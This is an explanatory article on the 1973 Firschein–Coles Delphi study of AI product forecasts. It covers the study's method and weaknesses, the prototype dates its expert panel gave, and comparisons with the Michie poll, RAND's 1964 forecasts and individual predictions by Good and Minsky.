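# The 1973 Firschein–Coles Delphi study: which AI milestones it forecast, and for when

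## How the study turned expert opinion into dates

For the 1973 Firschein–Coles Delphi study, four researchers in California drew up a list of 21 imagined artificial intelligence (AI) products, such as a "talking typewriter" that turns speech into text. They asked a panel of 41 AI experts to estimate a prototype date for each product, by which a first working version would exist, and a commercial date, by which it would be on sale. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's answers from each round.

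Oscar Firschein and Martin Fischler worked at the Lockheed Research Laboratory in Palo Alto, and their co-authors, L. Stephen Coles and Jay Tenenbaum, worked at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in nearby Menlo Park. All four did AI research, much of it on machine vision and robots. Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973) reported their results in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, a paper for the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in August 1973. In July 1974 they published a shorter account for engineers, "Intelligent machines are on the way", in IEEE Spectrum (1974), the magazine of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. They rounded the prototype dates in that account to phrases such as "about 1980" or "the mid-1980s".

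The project started with a somewhat different aim. Coles edited the *SIGART Newsletter*, the bulletin of the Association for Computing Machinery's AI interest group, SIGART. In its October 1972 issue, he announced a plan to estimate how likely particular technical advances were, relative to one another, and how they would affect society. Local chapters of SIGART, the IEEE Systems, Man, and Cybernetics Society and the World Future Society, all in the San Francisco Bay Area, had agreed to write a Delphi questionnaire together. Coles invited interested readers to help design it, and thought the newsletter or the ARPA network, a forerunner of the internet, might carry it to experts across the country.

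### What AI could do in 1973–74

The panel had modest machines to extrapolate from. The authors' survey of the field for IEEE Spectrum began with industrial robots such as the Unimate and the Versatran, which did assembly-line work without vision. A more advanced Hitachi machine used a television camera to pick objects off a moving conveyor belt. Laboratory vision programs could identify flat-sided blocks stacked on a table, or find the faces in a cluttered room and recognise a few of them. Some language programs handled fairly complex sentences about a simulated robot's surroundings, and others answered English questions about a database. Speech recognisers could handle a limited vocabulary and a few speakers. One program played checkers at master level, one played what the authors called trivial Go, and one played class B chess. The rating scale that Coles had printed for ACM SIGART put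 class B at 1600 to 1800 points, masters at 2200 and above, and Bobby Fischer at 2824. The same table listed the best chess program of October 1972 at 1500, one class below B.

The paper acknowledged several unsolved problems. Programmers could choose a good representation of a problem for a computer to solve, but nobody knew how to make the computer find one itself. Vision and speech programs had to build up from parts to the whole, and they soon had more possible readings of each part than they could handle. Theorem-proving programs slowed down as they acquired more facts because they could not ignore the irrelevant ones. To show how much knowledge ordinary language demands, the paper used a made-up sentence about a car that runs over a toy in a driveway, in which "it" means first the accident, then the toy, then the driveway. Several products on the study's list depended on progress with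 these problems.

### The questionnaire and the panel

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, devised the Delphi method for long-range forecasting and in 1964 published what may be the best-known early Delphi study, as Muehlhauser (2016) recounts in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* Dalkey (1968), who ran experiments on the method at RAND, listed its basic features in *Experiments in Group Prediction*. Experts answer individually, usually on paper, and nobody learns who gave which answer. The organisers share each round's answers with the group in the next round, usually as a statistical summary, and at the end express the group's opinion as a statistical score. The feedback distinguishes a Delphi study from an ordinary poll, and the anonymity is meant to let experts hold or drop an unusual opinion without embarrassment.

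Before asking for dates, Firschein and his co-authors needed a list of products to ask about. They divided AI into areas, examined what each could already do, imagined products that further progress might make possible, and repeated these steps until they were satisfied with the list. A forecast date is only meaningful if the product is clearly defined. Weak speech recognition already existed in 1973, for example, but the talking typewriter could be given a date because the authors specified that it must keep up with normal speech and make no more errors than a human typist. Other definitions were looser, and the authors had to sharpen several of them during the study.

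They then tested a draft questionnaire on AI experts at SRI and on Delphi specialists at two local forecasting organisations, the Institute for the Future in Menlo Park and Pacific House Associates in Palo Alto. The testers' suggestions led to changes in the questions and the product list. The authors also watched for phrasing that would prejudge the reply.

The 41 experts who took part included members of the International Joint Artificial Intelligence Council. Besides dates, Firschein and colleagues asked them to judge each product's applications and likely effects on society, considering separately how possible and how desirable each one was. The descriptions of outcomes as "very possible" or "doubtful" in the 1974 article come from this second half of the questionnaire. For example, the displacement of human secretaries by talking typewriters was judged "very possible".

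The three rounds took about five hours of each expert's time in total. The researchers also found it useful to interview experts in person after a round, because in conversation they offered comments and analyses that they would never have written on a form.

The 1973 paper also reprinted a table of forecasts for human-level AI from a separate poll reported by the British researcher Donald Michie. A later collection of AI predictions credited this table to "Firschein and Coles" as if it were a second survey, an error that Grace (2015) pointed out in *Michie and overoptimism*.

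### From many answers to one date

A Delphi study commonly reduces the panel's answers to a median, the middle answer when all of them stand in order. Take an invented panel of five experts who give these prototype dates for some product:

1978, 1980, 1983, 1990, 2010

The median is 1983, since two experts gave an earlier year and two a later one. The average would be 1988, because the one very late answer raises it. If the fifth expert had written "never" instead of 2010, nobody could calculate an average, but the median would still be 1983. This is the reason to use a median in forecasting, where a few people on any panel are likely to give extreme answers.

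The median's robustness can also hide disagreement. Suppose a second invented panel answers 1982, 1983, 1983, 1984 and 1985. Its median is also 1983, but its members nearly agree, whereas the first panel is split between people who expect the product soon and someone who expects to wait a generation. A reader needs the spread of the answers to tell these cases apart, and the 1974 article doesn't give the spread for its dates.

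Even a narrow spread would need careful reading in a Delphi study. Dalkey found that a wide spread in the first round usually shrinks steadily in later rounds. The experts may be learning from one another, or those who see that they are far from the group may feel some pull to move closer. An experimenter can tell the two explanations apart by asking questions whose answers are in an almanac and checking whether the group moves toward the truth as it converges, but nobody could run that check in 1973 on a question about 1985.

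### The workshop

Alongside the Delphi study, the authors presented their initial list of 21 products to the audience at a workshop session of the San Francisco chapter of the IEEE Systems, Man, and Cybernetics Society. Firschein was a past chairman of the chapter and headed its forecasting project.

The participants played consultants called in by the board of a fictional company, International Artificial Intelligence Products, Inc. In the scenario, the company has spent heavily to hire some of the best people in the field and must now choose its first product line from a list prepared by its technical staff. The participants had to say whether the products were feasible, where the problems lay, how the company might market them and how they might affect society.

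The workshop reached a consensus about which products were feasible and likely to be available within 15 years. This is a different kind of evidence from the panel's dates, because the workshop applied a single time limit to a whole batch of products, while the panel gave individual estimates. The consensus also came out of a group session, without the anonymity that is supposed to protect a Delphi study from the influence of confident speakers. The scenario may have encouraged optimism too, since participants acting as consultants to a company that had already hired its scientists had some reason to find a product it could sell. And because the authors tightened several definitions during the Delphi study, the two groups may not have judged the same descriptions.

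### Weak points in the method

In a box in the 1974 article, the authors described problems with the study. Five hours was a lot to ask of busy people. Some experts disagreed with part or all of the Delphi approach but did not think it worth their while to help revise the questionnaire, so they filled it in "in a half-hearted manner". The authors did not state in IEEE Spectrum how many did so, which matters because a median gives careless answers full weight.

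A second problem came from asking the experts to rate their own expertise. Such ratings are meant to give a specialist in speech recognition more weight on the talking typewriter than someone who works on chess. But an expert may be more modest than a novice, and the authors found that the ratings tended to bunch around "moderately expert", so specialists lost their extra influence and novices gained some.

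In the invented panel of five, suppose that the person who answered 1990 is the only real specialist, and that the organisers count a specialist's answer three times. The ordered list becomes 1978, 1980, 1983, 1990, 1990, 1990, 2010, and the median moves from 1983 to 1990. If the specialist modestly claims the same middling expertise as everyone else, the median stays at 1983, and readers can't tell from the result that it is seven years earlier than it should have been. The error could just as easily make the median too late, if the specialists were more hopeful than the rest, so this problem alone does not show that the 1973 dates are too early or too late.

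The authors tried to correct the problem by "calibrating" the responses with a technique from Andrew Lipinski of the Institute for the Future. They did not tell engineers how it worked or how far it moved any date. Lipinski was working on the questioning of experts at the time. *Computer-Assisted Expert Interrogation* (Lipinski, Lipinski and Randolph, 1972) covered probability distributions, among other things, but it is unclear whether it described the technique the four authors borrowed. They wrote that there did not seem to be any valid way to overcome the difficulty.

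Others doubted the method as a whole. In the same year as the IEEE Spectrum article, RAND, where Delphi was developed, published a critique by one of its own researchers. *Delphi Assessment* (Sackman 1974) measured the technique against the normal standards of social science, including those for sampling, test design and the use of experts. It concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and should give way to more rigorous questionnaires except perhaps as an informal aid to thinking. That exception fits the 1973 study rather well. The researchers said that preparing the questionnaire had been valuable in itself, because it forced them to analyse their field and confront its basic problems. This is a real benefit, but it has no bearing on the quality of the forecast dates.

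The panel came from within AI, so the estimates of when products would arrive came, broadly, from people whose careers depended on the field. Better questionnaires would not remove the doubt this raises. The authors did contact critics, some of whom saw little significant recent progress. One compared AI researchers to a man who climbs a tree and believes he has solved part of the problem of getting to the moon. The authors also knew that forecasters tend to overestimate what the near future will bring and underestimate the longer term. But knowing about a bias does not correct it, and a second or third round helps little if most of the panel shares it.

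A median date of 1980 shows that half the panel answered 1980 or earlier, but not that anyone on it saw an even chance of success by then. One expert may give the year by which a product is as likely as not, while another gives the year by which it is nearly certain, and the median combines both kinds of answer. Coles had hoped in 1972 for the relative probabilities of technical achievements. A reader cannot tell from a date of "about 1980" whether the panel would have been mildly surprised or astonished to see no prototype by 1990.

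## The products and the dates the panel gave

In July 1974, IEEE Spectrum illustrated nine of the 21 products and gave a rounded prototype date for each.

| Product | What it had to do | Prototype date |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic identification system | Recognise individuals by voice, fingerprint or face, with no human help | Late 1970s |
| Universal game player | Play many games at any level from novice to master, and learn a new game as a person would | By 1980 |
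| Voice-response order taker | Answer spoken questions about merchandise and make up orders | About 1980 |
| Automatic diagnostician | Diagnose illness from biological tests and the patient's answers | About 1980 |
| Industrial robot | Inspect and assemble products in many kinds of factory, coordinating eye and hand | About 1980 |
| Automated intelligence system | Monitor streams of data, connect facts and draw conclusions from them | Early 1980s |
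| Robot tutor | Interact with a student at close to the level of a human teacher, and tailor the course | Early 1980s |
| Talking typewriter | Type speech at normal speed, as accurately as a human typist | Mid-1980s |
| Computer-controlled artificial organs | Replace hearts, livers, lungs and other organs while keeping the body in balance | Mid-1980s |

The magazine article left out the panel's commercial dates, so the table has prototype dates only. The earliest and latest dates are less than a decade apart, although the products range from one that tells people apart by their fingerprints to one that replaces a failed liver. Every product had some kind of working forerunner by 1974. The meaning of a date therefore depends on how much better the prototype had to be than its forerunner, and some definitions specify this much more clearly than others.

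### Speech and language

Companies were already selling machines that responded to speech. Supermarket clerks could speak prices instead of keying them into a cash register, and airport baggage handlers could route luggage by calling out flight numbers and destinations. The machines' task was easy because the speaker would always say one of a few expected things.

The talking typewriter did not have that help. According to IEEE Spectrum, a voice typewriter built in 1974 could reliably transcribe 50 to 100 arbitrary words if the speaker said them one at a time. It could handle about as many in flowing speech, but only if it had enough information about the words to resolve ambiguities. Flowing speech is harder because there is often no gap between words. People find the boundaries by knowing the language. The authors thought a computer would also need knowledge of the language's structure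 and often of the meaning of what the speaker was saying.

One laboratory program used such knowledge in a small domain, recognizing spoken chess moves. When it could not tell which of two moves it had heard, it chose the one more likely to be played. A dictated letter can be about anything, so a voice typewriter has no equivalent of the rules of chess to help it choose between words. This helps explain why the panel dated the voice typewriter to the mid-1980s, as late as any product in the table.

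The order taker was forecast for about five years earlier. It is closer to the chess program because a catalogue limits what a caller is likely to say. The authors thought that an order taker built in 1974 could handle about 500 items, and that customers ordering from a longer catalogue would have to give code numbers. It could reply by stringing together stored words and phrases. Speech output was well ahead of speech recognition at the time. The Quantel Corporation in California had a voice-response system with a 16,000-word vocabulary, at least 160 times as many words as a voice typewriter could recognise.

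The typewriter forecast is easier to check than the order-taker forecast because its definition is more precise. A tester could time the typewriter, count its errors and compare the results with a typist's. For the order taker, the panel expected "more capable systems" by about 1980, but the article didn't specify how many items they had to cover or how often they could misrecognize a customer's words. Even a trivial improvement, such as a catalogue of 600 items instead of 500, would fit that description.

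The authors expected talking typewriters to take over office dictation and transcribe court hearings and meetings, and they thought people would use written transcripts more in general. If secretaries kept their jobs, their roles might change considerably. Order takers would make shops and wholesalers more efficient and let people control devices by telephone. They would also probably displace some workers and change shopping habits, and perhaps the character of shops.

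### Vision and robots

The automatic identification system has the earliest date in the table. A commercial device called the Identimat 2000 already identified people by measuring their hands, and Bell Telephone Laboratories had voice equipment meant to check the identity of credit card users. Checking a cardholder is easier because the machine only compares the voice with the one on file for that card. A system that isn't given a name has to compare the person with everyone on file, and designers struggled to build one that could distinguish more than 50 to 100 faces, fingerprints or voices, which might be enough for a small laboratory but not for an airport.

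The article described a practical compromise as possible in the near future for identifying people by voice, fingerprint or face. A person would describe the important features and a machine would make the decision. The panel expected fully automatic prototypes by the late 1970s, about five years after the study. The article attributed the difficulty to pattern-classification problems much like those that held back the talking typewriter, yet the panel expected the typewriter later. One plausible reason is that a fingerprint is a single fixed image, whereas a machine has to divide speech into words before it can classify them. The broad definition of the product may also have contributed to the earlier date, since success with fingerprints alone might have counted and the definition did not say how many people the machine had to tell apart.

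The article listed better control of secure areas and safer business transactions as potential benefits of identification systems. It also recorded "apprehension" that governments might use them to monitor individuals.

Industrial robots were further along in practice. Car manufacturers used growing numbers of them for repetitive jobs such as spot welding, which a robot could do by repeating programmed movements without sensing anything. The next step was to give robots vision and touch. General Motors' research laboratory had demonstrated a system that used vision to line up a wheel with the studs on a hub and then mounted the wheel.

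Laboratory robots could do more, but slowly. In SIGART (1973), Patricia Ambler of the University of Edinburgh described a robot known locally as Freddy. It had a moveable table, a mechanical hand with force sensors in its two palms, and two television cameras, one to scan the whole table and one to examine small areas in detail. Once someone had taught Freddy the job, an operator could tip a heap of toy parts onto the table and leave. Freddy would sort the parts, pick out those it needed, lay them out and put the toy together, which took about an hour and a half. At Stanford, a hand–eye machine could assemble a simple pump from parts scattered on a table.

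These machines worked with a few known objects on a clear surface. The same issue of SIGART reprinted a *Science* article about a critical review of AI by the British mathematician James Lighthill, who thought the prospects for work on robots were discouraging at best. In the article, John McCarthy of Stanford, one of the field's founders, said nobody knew a mechanism that could coordinate sight and movement, or pick out objects against a background, as well as people and animals routinely do.

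The definition of the industrial robot fits both views. It specifies inspection and assembly in "a wide variety" of factory environments, which was far beyond Freddy's abilities. But the panel's date of about 1980 is for prototypes "with eye–hand coordination skills", and General Motors' wheel-mounting system arguably had those before the article came out. The forecast is interesting only if the panel meant robots that could work in a wide variety of factories.

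According to the article, such robots would take over tedious assembly work, make production safer and turn out more reliable goods, perhaps tailored to individual tastes. In its strongest warning about jobs, the article called the possible displacement of production workers "a potentially serious economic and social problem".

### Expert advice and teaching

Much of the automatic diagnostician already existed as separate systems. Machines could do chemical analyses, count cells and interpret X-rays and electrocardiograms. Several interactive programs took in a patient's symptoms, test results and history, and returned either a diagnosis or a request for more data. Lockheed had a medical belt that sent readings from the wearer's body to a remote console for analysis.

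IEEE Spectrum listed three obstacles to joining these pieces. A machine could not observe a patient directly, programmers had to start from scratch for each application, and medical knowledge itself was crude. The panel's date of about 1980 is for systems that could accept data directly from patients, so it covers the first obstacle but has little bearing on the other two. Progress in AI would not have removed the third, because a program can't reliably diagnose a disease if doctors don't know what distinguishes it from similar ones.

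The authors expected the diagnostician to improve care for patients far from medical centres, and thought it would probably change what doctors did and needed to learn. They also said people might live longer, adding some population pressure.

The paper described the automated intelligence system as "a general augmenter of human intelligence", which would follow incoming data, put facts together and draw logical inferences that its users might have missed. The name is misleading to a modern reader, because the system was not meant to have a mind like a person's. Existing programs could group similar data, find the critical factors in a statistical analysis with many variables, or search a database for a chain of inferences linking two facts. People still had to choose the relevant information and put it into a form the program could use.

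To get from there to a system that gathered its own knowledge, researchers had to solve several of the problems that the authors listed as open. The slowdown of theorem provers would be especially troublesome, because a system that monitored data continuously would keep adding facts. Its sources would also disagree, and theorem provers lacked flexible reasoning. The authors' example of such reasoning was that everybody knows a whale is a mammal, but it is sometimes useful to treat it as a fish. Even so, the panel expected prototypes by the early 1980s. The definition gives no test for when a machine has produced an insight, so hopeful and sceptical experts could have been giving dates for quite different systems.

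Scientists, doctors, lawyers and publishers were the likely users. Governments might use the system to find new policy ideas and to monitor citizens.

The robot tutor had to meet a higher standard, since it had to interact with a student almost as a human teacher would. The authors contrasted it with "simple-minded programmed learning", meaning fixed lessons. The tutor would take in spoken answers and readings from sensors on the student's body, and fit the course to the individual. The best teaching programs of 1974 let students interrupt with unexpected questions about the subject. Researchers were planning programs that would ask probing questions, use the answers to model what the student understood, and work out how to bring the student from there to the desired understanding.

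The panel forecast a "full-fledged" tutor for the early 1980s. It depended on progress in language understanding and in the psychology of learning. Language programs of the time could do well on a narrow subject. A question-answering system from the Boston firm Bolt Beranek and Newman held data on moon rocks, and according to the *Science* article in SIGART, geophysicists who tried it soon forgot that they were there to see the program rather than the data. Another program could follow parts of children's stories from a school reading book. A tutor would also have to cope with wrong and half-formed answers, which are harder to understand than a geophysicist's questions. The article named no social effect specific to the tutor, but it included machines that provide instruction in a broader concern about people having less contact with one another.

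### Games

The universal game player best shows how much a product's definition can matter. The definition called for a machine that could play chess, checkers, Go, bridge, Scrabble, Monopoly and Kalah (a board game in which players move counters between pits) at any level from novice to master. Computers could already play chess, checkers, Go, Kalah and Scrabble.

These programs were all built separately. For each game, a programmer had studied how people play, extracted useful knowledge and laboriously found a way to represent it. The panel's date of 1980 was for a general player that could learn an unfamiliar game from its owner, much as a human opponent would. A machine that held seven separate master-level programs would meet the first part of the description but not this part.

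Someone teaching a person a new board game explains the rules in ordinary language, plays a few practice rounds and corrects mistakes. The learner has to understand the explanation, work out a useful way of thinking about positions and improve with little practice. A machine that could do this would need to understand language well and find its own representation of a problem, and the authors said that researchers had achieved neither. They also said that programs designed to be very general usually performed unacceptably badly.

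Oddly, the game player's date is slightly earlier than the robot tutor's and about five years earlier than the talking typewriter's. Perhaps the panel thought the rules of games were simple enough to make the language problem manageable. Some of the experts may also have been thinking of a collection of good game programs and paid less attention to the part about teaching. The rounded date is not enough to tell which explanation is right, but 1980 was a very bold forecast under the strict definition.

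The expected social effects were mild. People would mainly use the machine for recreation at home, and it might increase public interest in intellectual games. The article called it "somewhat doubtful" that the machine would draw people away from television.

### Artificial organs

The list of AI products includes computer-controlled artificial organs. Their connection to AI is control, because a replacement organ has to respond to the rest of the body, as a heart does when a person climbs stairs. The authors regarded experimental pacemakers that adjusted themselves by feedback, and life-support systems in satellites, as first steps.

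The panel expected prototypes in the mid-1980s, but AI experts were poorly placed to judge much of this product. An artificial liver has to do the liver's chemistry and keep working inside a body, and expertise in machine vision or theorem proving is little help in predicting when someone will build one. The definition also groups hearts, livers, lungs and "other organs" together and doesn't specify whether one working organ would be enough.

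The article said this work might lead to cyborgs, living organisms with electromechanical parts that adapt them to severe environments. It expressed more doubt that artificial organs would greatly extend human life, but said they could raise philosophical and legal questions about when a person with many artificial parts counts as dead or becomes a machine.

### The workshop's verdict and the other products

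The workshop judged that all nine of these products were feasible and likely to be available within 15 years. If the 15 years ran from 1973, they ended in 1988, a few years after the latest of the panel's prototype dates. The two groups therefore broadly agreed, although the panel dated prototypes and the workshop dated availability, which can come much later. If the workshop participants took "available" to mean on sale, they were allowing only about three years for the talking typewriter to go from prototype to sale.

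They put four more products in the same category, for which IEEE Spectrum gave no dates:

- an automated inquiry system
- a personal biological model, for monitoring a patient's body functions
- a machine–animal symbiont, which would combine a machine with an animal's brain and visual system
- an "insightful" weather analysis system

The symbiont is the strangest of the thirteen products. It would have used an animal's sight to avoid the unsolved problem of machine vision, but this would have required connecting a living brain to a machine. A group of engineers considered this as feasible as a better system for taking telephone orders. That judgment is hard to understand, and it is some reason to treat the workshop's consensus with caution.

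The article did not name the other eight of the original 21 products, or say whether the workshop had rejected them or expected them to take longer than 15 years. None of the thirteen named products translates between languages, moves around freely or has general human-level intelligence, the subject of Michie's separate poll.

The unnamed products may well have included household and mobile robots. The article's discussion of social effects mentioned machines that would offer domestic care, conversation, companionship and "even physical gratification", and devices that would find their own way through city streets, homes and offices. None of the nine illustrated products does these things.

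### Wider effects on society

The authors were unsure what would happen if people came to rely on machines for company and care, but they thought behavioural scientists should take an interest. They also expected machines to affect people psychologically by doing things that had until then set humans apart. The more practical risks were that fewer people might make the important decisions and that society might become completely dependent on machines for tasks such as weather prediction and economic forecasting.

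Some laboratory robots were already fast and strong enough to injure a person who got in their way. The authors considered a machine that was mobile, fast, strong and unpredictable extremely hazardous, particularly around children. They also asked who should decide whether a rule for making judgements that a designer had built into a machine was antisocial, and how anyone could validate it. They proposed a review board like those in medicine, with members from AI research and advisers from law and politics. The board could recommend legislation, set standards and suggest safety guidelines for robots that worked around people.

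## How optimistic the dates were for their time

Most of the 1973 panel's dates look fairly ordinary compared with other predictions of the period. The exceptions are the dates for products that needed a broad understanding of language and the world. Sixty-seven computer scientists had just estimated when machines would be as intelligent as human adults, and in 1964 RAND had published dates for teaching machines, artificial organs and several other developments that matched or resembled items on the panel's list. A few prominent researchers had made bolder forecasts in print, while some critics doubted the whole enterprise.

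### The Michie poll

The forecasts for human-level intelligence on page 116 of the 1973 paper appear to come from the Michie poll of 1972. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, described the respondents as British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence, but did not say who chose them or how. They estimated how many years it would take to build a computing system with the intelligence of an adult human. According to Muehlhauser, 27% answered 20 years or less, 32% between 20 and 50, and 42% more than 50.

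These figures add up to 101%, probably because of rounding. For example, if 60 people had split 16, 19 and 25 among the three answers, the exact shares would be 26.7%, 31.7% and 41.7%, which all round up. The actual number of answers is uncertain. Michie wrote of 67 people and Grace gives 63 respondents, but neither total can be split to give all three percentages, so perhaps a few people skipped this question.

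The median answer was 50 years, or 2022. The first two groups together make up 59%, so the middle respondent was in the second group, which answered 50 years. Respondents seem to have had only five answers to choose from, and Grace points out that some who expected human-level AI in 35 years may have rounded up to 50. If the second group's true opinions were spread evenly from 20 to 50 years, the median would be about 42 years, or 2014. That is still much later than the panel's latest prototype date, in the mid-1980s.

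Another summary of the same poll, AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, states that almost all participants expected to wait more than 20 years, which is hard to reconcile with the 27% who answered 20 years or less. The same page describes a rough three-way split between 20 years, 50 years and longer, which fits the percentages much better.

Grace found that the respondents were less optimistic than those in almost every later survey. Their median wait was 50 years, while most later surveys had medians of 30 to 40 years. When asked about the risk of machines ultimately taking over human affairs, about half of those who answered called it negligible. Most of the others called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming".

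Contractors for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation, assembled the collection of predictions that counted this poll twice, under "Michie" and under "Firschein and Coles". Michie had published the results as a graph and the four authors had published them as a table, so the poll looked like two surveys. Muehlhauser notes that the contractors compiled much of the collection without access to the original sources, which would have made the mistake easy to miss.

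The duplicate matters because, apart from the Michie poll, the collection has only eleven genuine predictions from before 1980. The extra entry makes it look as if a second group of experts had independently reached the same answers. It could also lead a reader to think that the 1973 panel expected human-level intelligence by about 2022, when that figure comes from a different group.

A respondent could, without contradiction, expect useful products soon and human-level intelligence much later. Michie made a similar distinction. He listed seven abilities a basic intelligent system should have, such as making plans, recovering from errors and learning from past failures. Each already existed in some experimental program, and he thought a primitive system with all seven was "not very far off". He treated the time needed to bring such a system near human performance as a separate question, and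 said there was no objective basis yet for predicting the rate of progress.

### RAND's forecasts of 1964

RAND's Delphi study is a better comparison for individual products. In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) collected forecasts for the next 50 years from 82 people in six panels, including one on automation and one on scientific breakthroughs. About half worked for RAND as staff or consultants. Most were engineers, scientists, mathematicians or economists, and a few were writers, so as a group they had less of a stake in AI than the 1973 panel.

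Gordon and Helmer drew most of the dates as bars on charts, but they listed the items in order of median date and gave some of the medians as numbers elsewhere in the report. The median for any other item must therefore fall between those of the nearest items before and after it with numerical medians. The ranges below show these limits, and do not show how much the experts disagreed.

| RAND forecast, 1964 | Median year | Closest product in the 1973 study | Prototype date |
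|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic translation with correct grammar | 1974–1979 | None named | – |
| Widespread use of sophisticated teaching machines | 1974–1979 | Robot tutor | Early 1980s |
| Implanted artificial organs made of plastic and electronic parts | 1975–1983 | Computer-controlled artificial organs | Mid-1980s |
| Automated interpretation of medical symptoms | 1979–1990 | Automatic diagnostician | About 1980 |
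| Widespread robot services, such as refuse collection and housework | 1979–1990 | None named | – |
| A machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | None named | – |

The two groups roughly agreed about medicine. A minority of RAND's experts expected automated diagnosis to take longer, partly because bacteria and viruses adapt, so the method would need continual revision. The 1973 study later made a similar complaint, that medical knowledge itself was crude.

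The AI experts were more cautious about artificial organs than RAND's panel had been nine years earlier. Gordon and Helmer described implanting artificial organs as common practice in their sketch of the world of 1984, but the 1973 panel expected only prototypes by then.

The panel's date for the robot tutor is also later than RAND's date for teaching machines. But one RAND questionnaire described a sophisticated teaching machine as one that chose its next question based on the student's last response, while the robot tutor was supposed to be close to a human teacher. The 1973 panel expected this much more capable machine only a few years later, so its forecast was probably the more optimistic one.

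Machine translation had lost some of its appeal by 1973. RAND's science panel had expected automatic translators between 1971 and 1975, even earlier than its automation panel did. But in 1966 an American advisory committee found that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text and that there was no immediate prospect of it. The US government then cancelled its funding for translation projects, as Muehlhauser recounts from a standard AI textbook. Michie called language interpretation "the graveyard of many well-financed projects" for machine translation. This history may help explain why the authors' 1974 article lists no translator among its thirteen products.

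The RAND report is somewhat inconsistent about household robots. The automation panel put them in the same item as robot refuse collectors and sewer inspectors, with a median date no later than 1990. But Gordon and Helmer's sketch of the conceivable world of 2100 listed household robots among the further advances. The 1974 article mentioned machines for domestic care but gave no date for them, so the two documents can't be compared directly on this point.

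The IQ machine is the closest thing in the RAND report to human-level intelligence. The item was originally about computers becoming the most significant intelligence on earth, but Gordon and Helmer later changed it to a machine that could answer the printed questions on standard IQ tests and score above 150. With the new wording, the median forecast was 1995 in one round and 1990 in the next, and the range of the middle half of answers narrowed from 1985–2025 to 1984–2000. A machine could pass this test without being able to do most of what an adult can, so the 1990 forecast does not show that RAND's experts were three decades more optimistic than Michie's respondents.

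RAND's dates are also clearer than the 1973 dates, because each is a year by which the experts saw an even chance of success. Three of the panels also gave the year by which they were 90% confident, which was typically 1.8 times as far away as the even-chance year. If the 1973 panel's dates meant the same thing and its members were similarly confident, a date of 1985 for the talking typewriter would have implied 90% confidence by about 1995. If they also disagreed as much as RAND's experts typically did, the middle half of their answers would have run from about 1981 to 1993. These figures are only illustrative, but they show how uncertain a forecast of "mid-1980s" could be.

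An even older forecast gave a date close to the panel's for automated intelligence systems, which would connect facts and draw conclusions. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider cited a study group on future research problems for the US Air Force. As Muehlhauser reports, the group thought it would be 1980 before machines could do much thinking or problem solving of military significance on their own. Thirteen years later, the panel expected a prototype of its system in the early 1980s.

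### Good, Minsky and *Life* magazine

Some of the best-known individual forecasts were much bolder, particularly about general intelligence. Muehlhauser traced several of them to their original sources for the Open Philanthropy Project, which was investigating risks from advanced AI. The mathematician and cryptologist I. J. Good made a series of dated predictions:

- In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which gives a range from about 1972 to 1989. The guess applied only if someone built one within a century, which Good thought more likely than not.
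- In 1962 Good's guess was 1978 for machines that could design better machines and tackle the hardest problems in science.
- In 1965 Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine, one far better than any person at every intellectual activity, before the end of the century.
- In 1970 Good expected such a machine in about 1994, give or take ten years.

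Between 1962 and 1970, Good pushed his central date for superhuman intelligence back by 16 years, so the expected wait grew from 16 years to 24. Even his 1970 forecast was far more optimistic than the Michie poll, since its date for superhuman intelligence was almost three decades before the poll's median date for human-level intelligence.

Marvin Minsky, one of the field's pioneers, was less exact. In 1961 he said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". In 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. If a generation is 25 or 30 years, that means the 1990s.

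A more famous prediction attributed to Minsky is probably not his. In November 1970 *Life* magazine published an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a mobile robot at SRI, where Coles and Tenenbaum worked. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being would exist in three to eight years, or between 1973 and 1978. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. In an interview published in 1997, he called the quotation "made up".

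There are good reasons to believe the denial. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. He also said that Darrach described watching Shakey hurry from office to office, though nobody had demonstrated the robot during the visit. Muehlhauser points out that Darrach misspelled the robot's name throughout and called Alan Turing "Ronald". Minsky later claimed to have shared John McCarthy's view that an intelligent machine might take anywhere from four to 400 years. But the earliest record Muehlhauser found of Minsky endorsing this view dates from 1981, so it is weak evidence of what he thought in 1970.

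Darrach also reported that other AI researchers found Minsky's timetable too hopeful, and that "give us 15 years" was a common reply. The Michie poll, taken two years after the article, casts some doubt on how common this view was, because only about a quarter of the respondents expected human-level intelligence even within 20 years.

Famous forecasts are a poor guide to what most researchers believed. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications contained no estimate of when human-level intelligence would arrive, and suggested that sceptical scientists may have had less reason to write about it. A poll avoids some of this bias because it also records the opinions of people who would never have volunteered a prediction.

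### The sceptics

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was the most substantial early critic. RAND published his report *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* in 1965, a year after its own optimistic forecasts, and he expanded it into the book *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972. He often wrote that digital computers could not do something, but made clear elsewhere in the report that he meant computers programmed with the techniques of the time. Muehlhauser expected the report to be unconvincing but judged it largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. He also found that AI researchers hardly responded to it, and those who did often misrepresented it.

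James Lighthill's critical review of AI came out in 1973, the same year as the Delphi study. The British government used it as the basis for ending support for AI research at all but two universities. Lighthill was pessimistic about robots, while the panel forecast versatile factory robots by about 1980, so not every informed person shared the panel's optimism.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, took a position between these critics and the optimists. In 1963 he expected the next ten or twenty years to bring "remarkable advances" in programs that used rules of thumb to solve problems, but little that was spectacular from simulated networks of nerve cells. He also thought that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. A decade later, the Delphi study and the Michie poll showed a broadly similar mix of hope for specialised programs and doubt about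 general intelligence.

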